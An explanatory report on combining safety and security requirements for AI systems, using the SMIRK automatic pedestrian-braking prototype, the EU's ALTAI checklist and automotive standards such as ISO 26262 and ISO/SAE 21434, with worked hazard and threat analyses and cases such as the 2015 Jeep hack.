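# Treating safety and security as one combined requirement for AI systems

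## The four attributes and the proposal to regroup them

Engineers try to make any machine that can hurt people both safe and secure. Safety concerns harm that the machine itself can do, usually by accident, while security concerns people who tamper with it on purpose. Engineers treat the two as separate disciplines, but in a modern car both depend on the same parts. A software fault can make the car brake hard, and so can an intruder who reaches the brake controller over a network.

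Machine learning adds accuracy and robustness to safety and security, so anyone writing an assessment scheme for AI has to decide how to group the four. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, put all four under one heading in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), Borg, Bronson and colleagues tried the list on a system that brakes for pedestrians and suggested two headings instead, one for accuracy and robustness and one for safety and security.

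### The four attributes in a braking car

Take a car that brakes by itself when a pedestrian steps in front of it.

Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment, so a safe system may still carry some risk. The car is unsafe if it often brakes hard on a motorway when the road ahead is empty and the lorry behind runs into it, even if nobody meant any harm and every component worked as its designers intended.

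Security means protecting a system against deliberate attack, so that outsiders cannot read anything without permission (confidentiality), change anything without permission (integrity), or stop the system from working (availability). The car is insecure if someone can send a forged brake command through its internal network. It is also insecure if someone can copy its camera recordings, even though the theft injures nobody.

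Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct on the inputs it is meant to handle. The car's camera software is more accurate if it recognises 93 of every 100 pedestrians in the daylight conditions it was designed for than if it recognises 80. But a single accuracy figure does not show whether the software misses people or detects people who are not there, and the difference matters a good deal for a car. A footnote in the High-Level Expert Group on AI's list makes this point and recommends tracking false positives and false negatives as well.

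Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when something disturbs its inputs or surroundings, by chance or on purpose. Software that detects pedestrians can score well on its test images and still lack robustness if it misses people at dusk, in drizzle or fog, or in unusual coats.

The phrase "by chance or on purpose" means that the definition covers deliberate attacks. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of AI for self-driving cars, lists noise, distribution shift (a gap between the training conditions and the road) and adversarial attacks among the things such software must withstand. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Suppose a printed pattern on a jacket hides its wearer from a car's camera software. The jacket causes an inaccurate output, exposes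 a lack of robustness, gives an attacker a tool and may lead to an injury, so it involves all four attributes.

Outside these definitions, people use the terms loosely. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found that the meanings of "safety" and "security" vary considerably with context, and they consider the ambiguity a serious problem where several engineering disciplines work on one system. In ALTAI's own glossary, for example, the entry on robustness is largely about preventing unintentional harm, which a car engineer would call safety. The entry on reliability is about behaving as expected on inputs new to the system, which is close to what most machine-learning researchers call robustness.

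### The seven European requirements and the second of them

The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. A first draft of its guidelines, in December 2018, drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page. Trustworthy AI, in the group's view, is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines turn that into seven requirements:

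1. Human agency and oversight: people can still decide for themselves and supervise the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks, avoids causing harm and gives correct, dependable results.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and control its quality and who may use it.
4. Transparency: people can trace and understand the system's decisions, and they know when they are dealing with a machine.
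5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is free of unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers weigh the effects on society, on nature and on later generations.
7. Accountability: someone answers for the results, and auditors can examine how the system came about.

The guidelines came with a checklist that developers use to assess their own systems. More than 350 stakeholders took part in piloting it, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) page, and the group published the revised version, ALTAI, on 17 July 2020. The group disclaims any guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements. The list has no legal force, unlike the EU's later AI Act, which divides the attributes in its own way.

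The second requirement, REQ2 for short, is the longest of the seven. It has four subsections.

| Subsection of REQ2 | What its questions cover |
|---|---|
| Resilience to attack and security | Cybersecurity certification; exposure to attacks on the training data or the model; test attacks by a friendly team; how long users will get security updates |
| General safety | Risk levels for each use; possible faults and their consequences; back-up systems; when a changed system needs a new review |
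| Accuracy | Harm from low accuracy; quality and representativeness of the data; monitoring; telling users what accuracy to expect |
| Reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility | Harm from unreliable behaviour; testing and logging; fail-safe plans; outputs with low confidence; systems that go on learning in use |

The expert group put security and general safety in separate subsections but had already mixed the two in some of its questions. The first question under security covers design faults, defects and outages as well as attacks, and one of the questions under general safety covers malicious use.

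Robustness is in the title of REQ2 but has no subsection of its own. The word appears in a security question about measures against attack and in a safety question about reviewing a changed system. A subsection on "accuracy and robustness" would have to take its robustness material from elsewhere, most likely from the reliability subsection.

Other bodies divide the requirements differently. Kuznietsov and colleagues compare the European requirements with the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also has seven headings. That framework lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" separately. They also mention researchers who make accuracy a separate requirement.

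### SMIRK, the system under assessment

Borg's team assessed SMIRK, an open-source research prototype from RISE Research Institutes of Sweden and its partners. It runs in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. Its design is simple enough to follow from end to end.

When the car's radar detects an object ahead, the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both hold their speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network trained on labelled pictures of pedestrians. If the network finds a pedestrian, the image goes through a last check, the "safety cage", which rejects it if it differs too much from the training data and applies a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians cannot be up in the air. If the image passes, the car brakes,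 always at full force in the first release.

The network receives an image only after the radar has raised the alarm. The whole chain therefore fails if the radar misses an object, which is a safety problem, or if someone has blinded it, which is a security problem, however good the network is.

SMIRK can fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for a "ghost", something that is not a pedestrian. In the 2021 study, Borg and colleagues considered ghosts the main hazard, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do little about a sudden stop that could cause a rear-end collision.

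*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), a later and much fuller account of the system, sets numerical targets for the attributes. The pedestrian recognition software must reach an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres. It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and its false alarms per image may not exceed 0.1%. Separate robustness requirements state that it must recognise pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their size, appearance or upright pose. All these requirements apply only on rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h and with at most one pedestrian present.

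That account includes no security requirements. The team was following ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. The standard excludes deliberate attacks, so the team gave security a low priority and left it out of the argument. As a running example, SMIRK illustrates safety, accuracy and robustness well, but it offers mostly plans for security.

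### The study and its suggestion

Those plans come from the 2021 study, a short paper at a workshop on ethics in software engineering. Borg's team wanted to know how far ALTAI applies to driver assistance and how to design SMIRK to satisfy it. Since a research prototype has no manufacturer, they invented "Company X", a supplier that sells finished driver-assistance systems directly to a carmaker. They also sketched four versions of the product, from a bare prototype with no network connection to a fleet of cars that retrain their neural networks overnight and share the results through the cloud.

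Two student authors read through ALTAI alongside the SMIRK documentation and drafted answers to its questions. Two researchers then refined the draft with them and added an explicitly ethical perspective, and four authors from the engineering firm Infotiv checked the result from an industrial perspective. Many of the answers can only describe what Company X would do or ought to do.

The team found every question in REQ2 relevant to driver assistance. They considered it an advantage that safety and security are in the same requirement, because car engineering recommends co-engineering them, which means coordinating the two kinds of work during development. But they wrote that the size of REQ2 makes the assessment unbalanced, and suggested splitting it into "Accuracy and Robustness" and "Safety and Security" as "a possible solution".

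By the end of the paper, Borg and colleagues write more firmly that REQ2 "covers too much and should be split", but this is still part of a recommendation to make the list more readable. Nothing in the paper suggests that the present arrangement had led anyone to overlook a hazard or an attack.

The suggestion was brief and came from one illustrative case study with a fictional supplier. The team did not write out the two new requirements, sort the existing questions between them, or have anyone fill in the old and new versions to compare the answers. They also did not say where the subsection on reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility should go. The claim about co-engineering rests on a single citation. These gaps don't make the suggestion a bad one, and a workshop paper is a reasonable place to raise it, but almost all of the case for the split has yet to be made.

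The team's answers complicate the proposal further. For the security questions, Company X would seek certification under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, and have outside experts audit the machine learning. The carmaker would lead most of that effort because SMIRK depends on the vehicle's internal network. For the safety questions, Company X would use ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448. So although the team welcomed a joint heading, it would address safety and security through separate certificates, with different organisations leading parts of the work.

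### Four meanings of "combined"

There is no contradiction in that, because "combined" can mean at least four things.

**A shared analysis** is a single search for everything that could go wrong, whatever the cause. A team working on SMIRK might start from an unwanted event, such as a car that brakes for no reason, and list a misread traffic cone and a forged brake command together as possible causes.

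**A shared process** allows two sets of specialists to do separate analyses, provided they coordinate. This is what co-engineering usually means. Schmittner, Ma and colleagues, writing about cars, describe it as coordination and interaction between the lifecycles, methods and techniques of the two disciplines. The security team might still keep its own list of threats, but the safety team would see it before the brake controller's design was final.

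**A shared requirement text** is a single heading or clause under which an organisation specifies and assesses both attributes. REQ2 and the proposed "Safety and Security" are combined in this sense, which is the proper meaning of "combined requirement".

**A shared verdict** is one result for both attributes, such as a single pass or score. It is the most consequential of the four because good evidence on one attribute can offset poor evidence on the other. On a joint scale, SMIRK might score reasonably well because of its detailed safety case, even though its team had set security aside.

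An organisation can have any of these without the rest. Company X would have a shared text but separate verdicts. A carmaker could coordinate its process closely and still publish two specifications, and two departments could fill in one joint form without speaking to each other.

This last possibility complicates the 2021 argument, which starts from a recommended process and concludes that a shared text has merits. The argument needs another premise to connect the two, perhaps that people will work on answers together if their questions appear on the same page. That is plausible, but Borg and colleagues did not argue for it, and their exercise could not have tested it because Company X has no safety and security departments to observe.

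## How a carmaker derives safety requirements and security requirements

Company X would have to show that SMIRK is both safe and secure, and car engineers have a separate method for each. They use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) to derive safety goals from the ways the car could hurt someone. They use threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to derive cybersecurity goals from what an attacker might want to steal, alter or block. They carry out both early in development, so that the goals can still shape the design. Neural networks also create many hazards that involve neither a fault nor an attacker, and engineers need further methods for those.

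### From a hazardous event to a safety goal

HARA is part of ISO 26262, a series of standards on functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) describes the method. Engineers first define the "item", the system that provides a function such as emergency braking. They then list the ways it could malfunction and combine each one with a driving situation. For example, unwanted full braking is a hazard, and combining it with driving at 120 km/h with a lorry close behind gives a hazardous event. The same hazard in an empty car park is a separate, much milder hazardous event.

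The team rates each hazardous event on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how often the car is in the situation the event involves. Controllability is how likely the people involved, including the driver and other road users, are to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very rare: less than once a year for most drivers | Simple: at least 99% of people avoid harm |
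| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of driving time | Normal: 90% to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of driving time | Difficult: under 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of driving time | – |

The percentages come from a guidance annex, so teams have some latitude. Each scale also has a class 0, for events that injure nobody, situations that are almost inconceivable, and malfunctions that practically anyone could handle. An event rated 0 on any scale needs no further grading.

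The three classes together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is labelled QM ("quality management"), meaning the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Of the 36 combinations, only one (S3, E4, C3) leads to ASIL D, and half lead to QM. Addition works because exposure and controllability rise in roughly tenfold steps, so adding their class numbers is much like multiplying probabilities.

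In a HARA, the team assumes that the malfunction happens rather than estimating how likely it is. The ASIL then sets how much work engineers must put into making it rare. For an ASIL D goal, the hardware part of ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours of operation, and the target for ASIL C is ten times looser. The team also has to ignore any safety mechanism already inside the item, because the rating is used to determine which mechanisms the item needs.

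Finally, the team writes a safety goal for every event that has an ASIL. Similar events can share a goal, which then takes the highest ASIL among them. Engineers break the goals into more detailed requirements and assign those to parts of the system.

In their 2022 account of SMIRK, Borg and colleagues wrote one top-level requirement that the system must start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians, and the "only if" covers ghost braking, which is braking when no such collision is imminent. Their HARA workshop rated a missed pedestrian as very high in severity but also high in controllability. It rated ghost braking as slightly lower in severity but very low in controllability, so the team considered ghost braking the main hazard.

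### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. This matters little for a conventional brake controller, which either follows its specification or does not, but it leaves out much of the danger in learned perception. SMIRK's network can meet its specification and still miss someone on the road with every component working normally.

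The usual remedies in ISO 26262 don't fit neural networks either. A 2021 study by Borg and colleagues gives code reviews and code coverage tests as examples. Both check instructions that a programmer wrote, but a network's behaviour comes mostly from its training data.

ISO 21448 fills this gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Engineers specify what the function should do, analyse the risks, and then search for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an odd reflection, that could make the function behave dangerously. If the response to such a condition is unacceptable, they change the function, perhaps by restricting where it operates, and repeat the analysis.

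Under ISO 21448, the team runs verification tests to show that the system can handle known hazardous scenarios. During validation, the team looks for scenarios nobody has thought of and uses the results to estimate how likely a car is to encounter one. The process also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, and it ends with a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO 21448 covers the function as a whole and gives less guidance on building the trained model inside it. ISO therefore published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard and with less agreement behind it. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety requirements for an AI component, the data, the training and testing, the argument that the result is safe enough, and monitoring once cars are on the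 road. Borg's team worked before the specification existed and used a framework from the University of York instead. That framework required 34 documents and other pieces of evidence for SMIRK's one network.

Safety alone can therefore require work under three documents, so combining safety and security in one requirement means adding security to something that already has several parts.

### From an asset to a cybersecurity goal

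TARA comes from ISO/SAE 21434, which ISO developed with the engineering association SAE International and published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It applies to vehicles in series production, so the SMIRK prototype would be exempt but Company X's finished product would not. The analysis has these steps:

1. **Asset.** The team lists what is worth protecting and which property matters. For the brake request that SMIRK sends to the brakes, the property is integrity. For stored camera recordings it is confidentiality.
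2. **Damage scenario.** The team describes how a road user would suffer if the asset lost that property. The standard counts vehicle owners as road users, so the harm can be to someone's bank account or privacy.
3. **Threat scenario.** The team describes what could compromise the asset, such as a forged brake request.
4. **Attack path.** The team works out the deliberate actions that would bring the threat about, one by one.
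5. **Attack feasibility.** The team rates how easy each path is: high, medium, low or very low.
6. **Impact.** The team rates the damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.
7. **Risk value.** The team combines impact and feasibility into a number from 1 to 5.
8. **Cybersecurity goal.** The team decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. If it chooses to reduce the risk, it writes a goal that the design must meet.

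Step 5 requires the most judgement. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) explains that the standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility and only gives three example approaches. In the most detailed, which is based on attack potential, the team assigns points to an attack for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity for access and equipment it requires. More points mean a harder attack, so feasibility is high up to 13 points, medium from 14 to 19, low from 20 to 24, and very low from 25. A quicker approach uses only the attack vector, which is whether the attacker can work over a network, from nearby, through local access or only by physically handling the car. The third uses part of a scoring system for software vulnerabilities. If several paths lead to the same threat, the team can use the rating of the easiest one.

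For step 7, the standard includes an example matrix, which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix is optional, because all the annexes to ISO/SAE 21434 are informative, according to the foreword to the Indian edition in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Road Vehicles — Cybersecurity Engineering* (2024). Companies may use a formula or a matrix of their own. A very difficult attack that could kill someone can also get the same risk value as an easy attack that would do much less harm. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists three ways to reach a risk value of 3: a severe impact with low feasibility, a major impact with medium feasibility, and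 a moderate impact with high feasibility.

### UN Regulation 155 and the current editions

Although ISO standards are not legally binding in themselves, carmakers must meet the cybersecurity requirements of UN Regulation 155 in countries that apply it. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and compliance is a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a model of vehicle. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and must then show for each vehicle type that it has identified and dealt with the risks. It must also monitor for attacks after the cars are sold and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

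The EU applies Regulation 155 through its General Safety Regulation, and since July 2024 has required all new vehicles in the categories covered to comply. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024), in *TOMSAC*, explain that ISO/SAE 21434 was published in August 2021 to help manufacturers put Regulation 155 into practice, and the industry now uses it widely. They add that Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, makes compliance with Regulation 155 a condition of approval and requires manufacturers to consider cyber-attacks that affect safety. These duties fall on the carmaker, so Company X would have to supply evidence that the carmaker needs to gain approval.

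| Document | Subject | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctioning electronics | Second, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from functions that work as designed but fall short | First, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components | First, 2024 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity engineering | First, 2021 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity as a condition of type approval | In force since 2021 |

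Both of the main standards are under revision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), the draft third edition of one part of ISO 26262, went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026. *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists the part that contains HARA under the working title "Product development at the item level".

The second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will take longer. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), one of the working group's leaders, expected work on it to start in 2026 and last at least three years, with no change in scope or structure. Two companion projects had delayed it. One of them has since produced a draft specification on "cybersecurity assurance levels" and "targeted attack feasibility", dated July 2026 in DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026). An assurance level sets how rigorous the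 security work must be, so it is more similar to the ASIL than the risk value is.

### One false alarm through both methods

Suppose a car with Company X's finished product is travelling at 120 km/h on a motorway. The road ahead is empty and a lorry is close behind when the car suddenly brakes at full force. This setting is hypothetical, because SMIRK's developers intended the system for country roads, but Borg and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a sudden, unprovoked stop on a highway at high speed "could be disastrous". The ratings that follow are illustrative.

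This event is a little different from the ghosts in the 2022 account. There, a ghost was an animal, a traffic cone or some other real object that the network took for a pedestrian. On an empty road, the radar would first have to raise a false alarm. At least three kinds of cause could lead to the braking:

- A memory fault corrupts the braking software, which sends a brake request for no reason. This is a malfunction, so it falls under ISO 26262.
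- The radar picks up an echo from a sign gantry, and the network classifies a shadow in the camera image as a pedestrian. Nothing is broken, so ISO 21448 applies.
- An intruder sends a forged brake request over the car's internal network. This is an attack, so it falls under ISO/SAE 21434.

**The safety team** gives the event S3, because a lorry hitting a car at that speed could kill the people inside. It chooses E3, because it estimates that cars spend between 1% and 10% of their driving time on motorways with someone close behind. It chooses C3, because the driver cannot counteract the braking and the lorry driver has little time to react. The three numbers add up to 9, so the event gets ASIL C. If the team's estimate of driving time were above 10%, it would choose E4 and the event would get ASIL D.

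The safety goal might be that the system must not brake at full force unless a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To meet it at ASIL C, engineers could add a second, independent check on every brake request. Under ISO 21448, they would start from the same dangerous behaviour but look for echoes and shadows that the system could mistake for a pedestrian.

**The security team** takes the integrity of the brake request as its asset and the same emergency stop as its damage scenario, with a severe safety impact. It can take an attack path from the emergency braking case study in *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The attacker uses a phone to connect to the car by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, takes over the unit that handles outside communication, studies its software and sends forged commands to the brake controller. The first column of figures below shows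 the paper's scores for that path. The other two columns show invented scores, one for a roadside attack that deceives both radar and camera, and one for the Wi-Fi attack after someone has published a tool that automates it.

| Factor | Wi-Fi attack | Roadside deception | Wi-Fi attack with published tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 1 (up to a week) | 4 (up to a month) | 0 (up to a day) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 8 (several experts) | 3 (proficient) |
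| Knowledge of the system | 7 (sensitive) | 3 (restricted) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy) | 4 (moderate) | 1 (easy) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 7 (bespoke) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 15 | 26 | 4 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low | High |

Before the tool appears, the Wi-Fi attack is the easier of the two paths, so the feasibility is medium. For medium feasibility and severe impact, the example matrix gives a risk value of 4. The cybersecurity goal might be to protect the integrity of brake requests. Engineers could meet it by having the brake controller reject any message without a valid cryptographic code. This would not block a brake request triggered by the gantry and the shadow, because SMIRK itself would send it with a valid code.

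Once the tool is available, feasibility rises to high and the risk value to 5, although the car has not changed. A team that rated feasibility by attack vector alone would miss this, because Wi-Fi access from nearby counts as medium with or without the tool. The choice of approach can therefore determine whether the rating reflects new developments. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), a worked TARA of an automatic headlamp, uses both approaches side by side in its feasibility table, which at least makes such differences visible.

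### What carries over and what does not

The security team can use the safety team's severity ratings almost unchanged. ISO/SAE 21434 makes only one other document binding on its users, the part of ISO 26262 that contains HARA. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) notes that teams must derive the safety impact in a TARA from that part. S3 corresponds to severe, S2 to major, S1 to moderate and S0 to negligible. HARA has no counterpart to the financial, operational and privacy ratings in a TARA, so it does not cover harms such as the theft of camera recordings.

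The lowest security rating, a risk value of 1, is also close to what QM means in a HARA. ISO allows companies to skip much of the detailed design and validation work for threats with this rating, and suggests that they can justify this partly by pointing to their quality management.

A TARA does not rate controllability separately, although some researchers have proposed adding such a rating. Exposure is even harder to transfer. It is a frequency that engineers can estimate from driving data, and it changes slowly as traffic does. Attack feasibility is a judgement about how much effort an attacker would need, and a single publication can overturn it. An attacker can also wait until a lorry is behind the car, in which case the share of driving time spent with one there no longer matters.

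The two ratings also differ in that exposure describes the situation around the car, while feasibility describes the cause of the event. HARA deliberately does not rate how likely the cause is, because the ASIL is meant to reduce that likelihood. Feasibility therefore does not fit naturally into the ASIL calculation.

Li and colleagues replace the two calculations with one matrix of severity, controllability and attack feasibility, and convert the result into both an ASIL and a security risk level. For unneeded braking, with severity at 2 and controllability at 3, they get ASIL C and security level 4. The ASIL looks reasonable, and a conventional HARA with S2, E4 and C3 would give the same one. But if feasibility rises by one step in their matrix, the result becomes ASIL D. With the published tool, it rises above ASIL D into a category for risks "beyond normally acceptable levels". It makes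 sense to look for faults and attacks together, since both can end in the same emergency stop. But under their single rating, engineers would have to redo the protection against memory faults because someone had released a hacking tool, even though the faults had become no more likely or dangerous.

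## How safety and security requirements depend on and conflict with each other

A car's brake controller needs different protections against memory faults and forged brake requests, and one protection can help or hinder the other. *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010) distinguishes four relations between safety and security. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015), a paper on industrial control systems, uses the same four. The car examples in this table are illustrative.

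| Relation | Meaning | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | Safety relies on meeting a security requirement, or the reverse | The car brakes safely only if nobody can forge a brake request |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | A plausibility check on brake requests stops some faulty ones and some forged ones |
| Antagonism | Requirements or measures conflict | Doors must unlock after a crash but stay locked against thieves |
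| Independence | Neither affects the other | Encrypting stored camera recordings does nothing to the brakes |

Li and Hankin defined the relations between safety and security requirements precisely enough for a computer to check. An engineer first lists the conditions that make a system safe, unsafe, secure or insecure. The "safety degree" is the number of safe conditions the system meets minus the number of unsafe ones, and the "security degree" works the same way. A change to the design is reinforcing if it raises one degree without lowering the other, and conflicting if it raises one and lowers the other. This helps engineers notice a conflict but not settle it, because every condition has equal weight, so a door that jams after a crash might count the same as a weak password on the radio.

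Dependence, conflict and independence are relations between particular requirements and measures, so one measure can be part of several. Safety depends on authenticating brake requests, but authentication also takes time and can delay the brakes. Independent measures can also start to conflict, for instance if encrypting camera recordings slows down pedestrian recognition because both run on the same processor.

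*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares 14 modelling methods and concludes that researchers still poorly understand how safety and security interact. None of the methods has a new way of measuring trade-offs between the two.

### Dependence and the Jeep attack of 2015

In July 2015 *Wired* described a test drive in which two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that they broke in through the touchscreen entertainment system and from there reached other systems in the car. They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, said that some of these entertainment systems appeared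 to accept connections over the Sprint mobile network.

The brakes stopped working without wearing out or malfunctioning, because their safety depended on the security of the entertainment system. A safety team looking only at the entertainment system would have had little reason to rate it as critical to safety.

The researchers' report reached NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, on 20 July. Three days later Fiat Chrysler filed a safety recall for about 1.4 million vehicles, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) later put at 1,416,903. The company therefore used a safety procedure to deal with what its own filings called "Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities", although the regulator's file listed no complaints, crashes or injuries, only the public demonstration.

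CERT/CC also noted that the cars' safety systems would mitigate such an attack but not completely prevent it, so they reinforce security to a limited extent.

Because safety depends on security, a manufacturer has to address security in its safety case, the argument and evidence that a system is acceptably safe. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls a safety case that ignores security "incomplete and unconvincing". It also says that security controls weaken as attackers improve, which shortens the useful life of installed equipment.

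Security can also depend on safety. A plan to respond to an intrusion by disconnecting the compromised unit works only if the car can still brake without that unit.

### Doors that must open after a crash

Nhlabatsi, Laney and Nuseibeh (2008), in *Feature interaction*, describe a car with an anti-theft system that keeps the doors locked and a crash protection system that unlocks them when something strikes the front bumper. If a thief hits the bumper with a hammer while the car is stopped at a junction, the crash protection system unlocks the doors and the thief gets in.

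Each system does what its designers intended and would cause no trouble in a car without the other. Nhlabatsi and colleagues express this in logical terms. Suppose specification S1 satisfies requirement R1 in context W1, and S2 satisfies R2 in W2. Engineers expect the two systems together to satisfy both requirements, but they may not if W1 and W2 overlap. Here the contexts overlap in the door locks, which both systems control.

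The thief succeeds because safety has priority in this example. Without a priority rule, the two systems would compete for control of the locks, and nobody could predict the result. If security had priority, the doors might stay locked after a real crash and keep rescuers out.

Attackers can use other safety functions in this way. Kolb and colleagues mention intruders who set off a fire alarm to release a fire-safety lock.

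### Authentication that delays the brakes

Brake requests inside a car typically travel over the CAN bus, a very reliable network that was not designed with security in mind, according to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues. The main remedy is a message authentication code, a short value that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation to check that the message is genuine. The codes have to be lightweight because CAN messages are small and bandwidth is limited.

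Suppose SMIRK and the brake controller share a 20-millisecond cycle. SMIRK decides to brake at the start of a cycle, and the controller acts on any request it has accepted by the end. The worst-case times below are illustrative.

| Step | Without authentication | With authentication |
|---|---|---|
| SMIRK prepares the request | 4 ms | 4 ms |
| SMIRK calculates the code | – | 1 ms |
| The request waits for the network | 8 ms | 8 ms |
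| The request crosses the network | 1 ms | 2 ms |
| The controller verifies the code | – | 2 ms |
| The controller checks plausibility | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Total | 18 ms | 22 ms |
| Margin before the 20 ms deadline | 2 ms | −2 ms |

Authentication adds only 4 milliseconds, during which a car at 70 km/h travels about 8 centimetres. But this makes the request miss the end of the cycle and wait for the next one, which delays it by 20 milliseconds, or about 39 centimetres of travel.

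The network would usually be less busy and the request would arrive in time, but safety engineers can't rely on this because they plan for the worst case. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, by Menon and Vidalis, describes a security measure that makes this planning even harder. Some attackers work out secret keys by timing the calculations, and one defence is to add a random delay.

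Several changes could recover the lost time. Giving brake requests a higher priority on the network might cut the wait from 8 milliseconds to 5 and the total to 19. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues recommend hardware with enough processing power and lighter encryption. SMIRK may not need to encrypt its brake requests, since their content is hardly secret and authentication alone would detect a forgery.

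For convoys of connected vehicles, they also suggest sending safety-critical data immediately and applying more thorough security measures only to the rest. This would be a poor trade-off for SMIRK, because its most urgent messages are the ones an attacker would most like to forge.

### Patches and approved software

A safety case describes a particular version of the software. Menon and Vidalis explain that after any change, safety engineers must revalidate the system as rigorously as its criticality requires. But security engineers need to install patches continually as new threats emerge.

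If someone published a way to break into Company X's communication software, the company might have a patch four days later but need six weeks to repeat the braking tests. During those weeks, it could either leave a known vulnerability unpatched or release the patch before testing its effect on the brakes.

A security patch can disable a safety function. Li and Hankin analyse a hypothetical pipeline in which a pump and a valve must shut off when a sensor reports abnormal pressure. If an attacker jams the connections to the control centre, a back-up reaction still shuts them off. But a security patch accidentally blocks the back-up, and the protection against overpressure fails.

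Sabaliauskaite and colleagues propose "dual-banking" for a related problem, the time vehicles spend out of service during updates. The vehicle installs the new software in one of two memory banks while running on the other. This removes the downtime but does not shorten the six weeks of testing.

Fiat Chrysler's response to the Jeep attack suggests a better way to gain time. On 23 July 2015, the day of the recall, the company introduced network measures to block remote access to certain vehicle systems, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. These measures required no action from owners or dealers.

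The permanent patch, which owners could install from a USB device, took much longer to reach the cars. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) shows 537,305 repaired vehicles (38% of the total) in the first quarterly report, from October 2015, and 1,134,759 (80%) by July 2016. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows 1,397,612 a year later, or almost 99%. Fast testing would have done little for owners who waited months to install the patch, but a block in the network could protect them at once.

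### Requirements that clash in a braking system

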